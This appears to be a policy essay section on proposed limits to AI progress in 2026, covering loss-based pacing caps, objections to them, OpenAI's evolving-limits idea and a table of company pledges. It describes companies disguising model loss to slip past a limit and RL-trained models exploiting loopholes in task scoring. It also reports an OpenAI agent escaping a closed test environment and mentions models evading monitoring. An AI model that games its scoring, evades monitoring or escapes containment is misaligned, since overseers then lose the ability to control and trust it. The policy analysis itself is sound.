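Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily evade the limit by training a model so that its loss looks worse but it remains just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that an extremely capable model needn't use the letter Z. If a developer trained a model to treat any token containing a Z as a one-in-a-billion event, and such tokens made up 1% of the test text, the model's loss would rise by about 0.2, enough to hide more than a year of progress even at OpenAI's recent pace.

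An evaluator who watched the training would probably notice anything so crude. Larsen and his coauthors also think a loss limit is harder to game than a rule requiring a company to argue convincingly that its model is safe, because the limit at least involves a definite number. Manheim likewise thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, unless a developer sabotages it.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. A model can learn to exploit loopholes in how a practice task is scored. Anthropic has thousands of practice tasks and says flawed ones contributed to some of its recent incidents. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to do as much reinforcement learning as they can, so it is hard to know how much difference a limit would make.

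All three objections apply much more strongly to a limit on loss alone than to the limit Pachocki suggested, based on perplexity "and other measurements". He also mentions some of the same weaknesses in his post. Larsen and colleagues list four he names: the figures are hard to compare between companies, they have no clear link to tests that anyone could act on, they miss progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go.

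Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers people worry about but harder to measure. METR, for example, gave a wide range for the speedup at Anthropic.

Another weakness of a limit on any measure of a model's ability is that companies can keep looking for better training methods while it holds, as Stein-Perlman and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, both note. If a limit lasts six months and research continues at its old pace, the first model trained afterward may include six months of improvements at once. Stein-Perlman would rather cap the computing power that companies use or require a delay before they deploy new models. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a very short deployment delay.

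Larsen and his coauthors considered a simple version of the proposal, in which companies would not train any model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They concluded that it would be good, but worse than other ways to slow down, and that it might form part of a better set of rules. That seems fair, because a rough limit may still slow the most expensive part of the race even if companies can partly evade it, as long as nobody mistakes it for a guarantee of safety.

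### Limits that evolve

On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, built on Pachocki's idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026) quotes their two principles, that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that a company should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

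Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people's own abilities grow. Loosening them because safety methods had improved would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI wants the rules to apply to all the leading companies so that cautious ones don't fall behind.

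A limit that evolves avoids the problem the Reserve Bank of Australia had with its date, but someone has to decide when to change it. If the companies decide, they can loosen it whenever it becomes a burden. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, so their proposal, like the American aid plan of 1950, has no starting figure to check against. They also didn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

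Downes calls the statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That accurately describes November 2026, but it may be unfair to the proposal. A company that wants a shared limit has to leave the others something to negotiate, and OpenAI had published the data needed for such a negotiation.

Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future, and that every leading company should be willing to make the same commitment. The promise is very strong, but the condition that would trigger it is very vague. OpenAI's behavior in September is better evidence of what it might do. After one of its agents escaped from a closed test environment, the company paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost". The pause showed that OpenAI will sometimes accept a loss, but it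 doesn't oblige the company to do so again.

### What each company has bound itself to

By early December 2026, the companies had made far more proposals than pledges.

| | Pledged or already done | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Gives outside evaluators access like an employee's; waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors; delayed its next model by at least six weeks; published its loss curve | Longer waits for all companies; laws on testing, evaluators and speed; shared measures that go beyond loss |
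| **OpenAI** | Signed the White House accord; paused its most capable models in September; published its loss figures | Common limits based on perplexity and other measures; limits that evolve as safeguards improve |
| **Google, Meta and Musk's xAI** | Signed the White House accord | Musk and Google DeepMind's chairman have endorsed a slower pace |

Among the pledges, only Anthropic's 14-day wait directly restricts how a company develops its models, and Anthropic could drop it without breaking any law. The delay and the September pause are past actions, not promises. The rest of the middle column mostly helps outsiders see what the companies are doing.

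Nobody had offered to be bound by a specific limit if certain competitors agreed to it by a certain date. A company could have signed such a pledge, as countries signed the Kyoto Protocol, and owed nothing until enough others joined. Sacks couldn't then have called the company's support for a slowdown empty, and a competitor that refused to sign would have had to explain why. Antitrust law may be part of the reason no company has tried this, since Amodei says some forms of coordination need government support. The White House could provide that support, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation.
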